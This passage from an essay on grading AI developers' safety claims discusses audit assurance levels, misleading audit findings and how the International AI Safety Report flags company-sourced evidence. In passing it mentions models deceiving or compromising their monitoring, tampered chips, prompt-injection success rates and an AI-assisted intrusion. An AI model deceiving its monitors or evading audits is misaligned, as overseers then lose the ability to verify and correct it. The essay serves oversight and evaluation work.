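| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
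| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | New methods of evasion; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest, for example, that a company might count as one of the most advanced if, in the past year, it had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They intend AAL-4 for very high stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

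An analyst can use an AAL alongside the letters and numbers because it describes the audit, while they describe the company and its claim. An AAL-1 audit could confirm a reported test score and raise that claim's grade to a 1. It shouldn't raise a claim about internal practice to a 1, because at that level the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares its policies with what staff do, which could reveal that the company had published only its best results.

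Existing reviews don't always fit a single level. METR's study of Anthropic's pace had roughly the length and access of an AAL-2 audit, but it relied on Anthropic's specialists for part of the analysis, whereas an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to draw its conclusions from direct evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also describe ways an accurate finding can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved product but not a riskier internal model. They may test a set-up that the company later changes by adding a tool or loosening a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of a larger system. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal. An analyst can guard against most of these mistakes by writing down exactly which system a claim covers.

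Two of their other proposals would improve the grading procedure. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, and grades could lapse the same way. They also say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise a company could turn every tester away and stay at F indefinitely without penalty. Under this rule, the analyst would keep the F, since there is still no record, but lower the number of any claim the refused test would have checked.

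Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. This interest is a reason to be cautious about the minimum levels the paper recommends, but it has little bearing on the descriptions of what each kind of audit would miss.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles company evidence

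The *International AI Safety Report* has to use developers' claims without grading them, because much of the evidence on frontier models comes only from developers. In the reference list, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any work published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half its authors at one. System cards and many scientific papers from company laboratories get an asterisk.

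Two people applying the rule will nearly always agree, which is a great advantage, but the rule is very coarse. A company's admission that its model misbehaved gets the same asterisk as a boast about a benchmark. A company-funded university study gets no asterisk if at most half its authors work in the industry, although drug research shows that the source of funding matters.

The text also attributes some claims. In the chapter on cyberattacks, "one AI developer reported" that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. This is the espionage case that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Readers can tell from the attribution that the figure is a company's own, but not how far to believe it.

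The attribution disappears in the summary at the head of the same chapter, which states as fact that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous attacks, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. An earlier update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), does something similar with prompt injection. Its main text describes the falling success rates "as reported by AI developers", but its highlights say only that "tests show" attackers still succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. Busy officials mostly read the summaries, so a grade should be short enough to include wherever the claim is repeated.

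In one table, the 2026 report comes closer to grading. It lists types of cyberattack that have become more common or more sophisticated, judges how far AI contributed to each, and gives its reasons. For phishing and deepfakes, the report considers it "very likely" that AI contributed, because the task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources describe attackers using it. For stolen data and passwords, it judges that AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

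Most of the quotations in that table come from sources with asterisks. Several companies reporting the same trend are better evidence than one, provided they observed different attacks. But if they all sell security products, they may share a reason to make the threat sound serious.

### Objections to grading

A grade like C3 looks more exact than it is. Samet's Army captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade, and there is no reason to expect AI analysts to agree more closely. The Bayes calculations also look more exact than they are, because nobody has measured the pass rates they use. If a faulty safeguard would pass the outside test 60% of the time instead of 30%, a pass raises the probability that the safeguard works to 67% instead of 80%.

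The best response is to print the reasons with every grade and to test the procedure. Several people could grade the same 20 claims separately and publish how often they agreed. If their grades were usually within one step of each other but rarely matched, the procedure should use broader bands. Until someone runs this test, readers should treat the difference between a 2 and a 3 as a matter of judgement. The difference between a 1 and a 3 is more reliable, because only a claim with independent confirmation can get a 1.

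The letter also combines honesty with competence. An analyst can partly separate them by recording which way a developer's errors go. Careless errors should fall in both directions, while slanted ones should mostly favour the company. This takes more errors than one might expect. If a developer has made ten errors and eight favour it, carelessness alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 5.5% of the time:

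(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 5.5%

The three numbers are the number of ways in which eight, nine or all ten errors could favour the company. Few developers have ten documented errors of one type, so the analyst will often have to leave the question open. Even a clear pattern would not prove dishonesty, because people who hope for a good result tend to check a bad one more carefully.

Candid companies have more reason to object. Anthropic got a C for internal practice partly because it let METR look. A competitor that admits no outsiders gets an F, but a customer might well prefer that competitor because Anthropic's grade comes with a list of mistakes.

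Counting errors as a share of checked claims reduces this unfairness, and two more rules would help. If a company reveals its own error before anyone else finds it, graders should still count the error but also count the disclosure as a correct statement of fact. They should also give the cause of every F, because a company that has just published its first model deserves a different reaction from one that has refused three requests for access. These rules won't stop a journalist or a competitor from quoting only the mistakes, so some companies may still decide that openness would do them more harm than good. Laws that require every large developer to disclose the same things would help more than any change to the grades.

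Graders can also come under pressure. A government may want its own country's models to look safe and foreign ones to look backward. A developer can stop inviting a tester that grades it harshly, and its investors could gain or lose money if its letter grade changed. The pressure would probably grow if regulators or insurers began to rely on the grades.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protections for auditors that would also suit graders, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. But they think the highest levels probably require government involvement, which would bring back some of the political pressure. They suggest that several countries might need to be represented.

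The *International AI Safety Report* already works somewhat like this. Governments and international organisations nominate its expert panel, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but the writers had full discretion over the text. A grading body could copy that arrangement and also publish the companies' comments, so readers could see which grades changed after a complaint.
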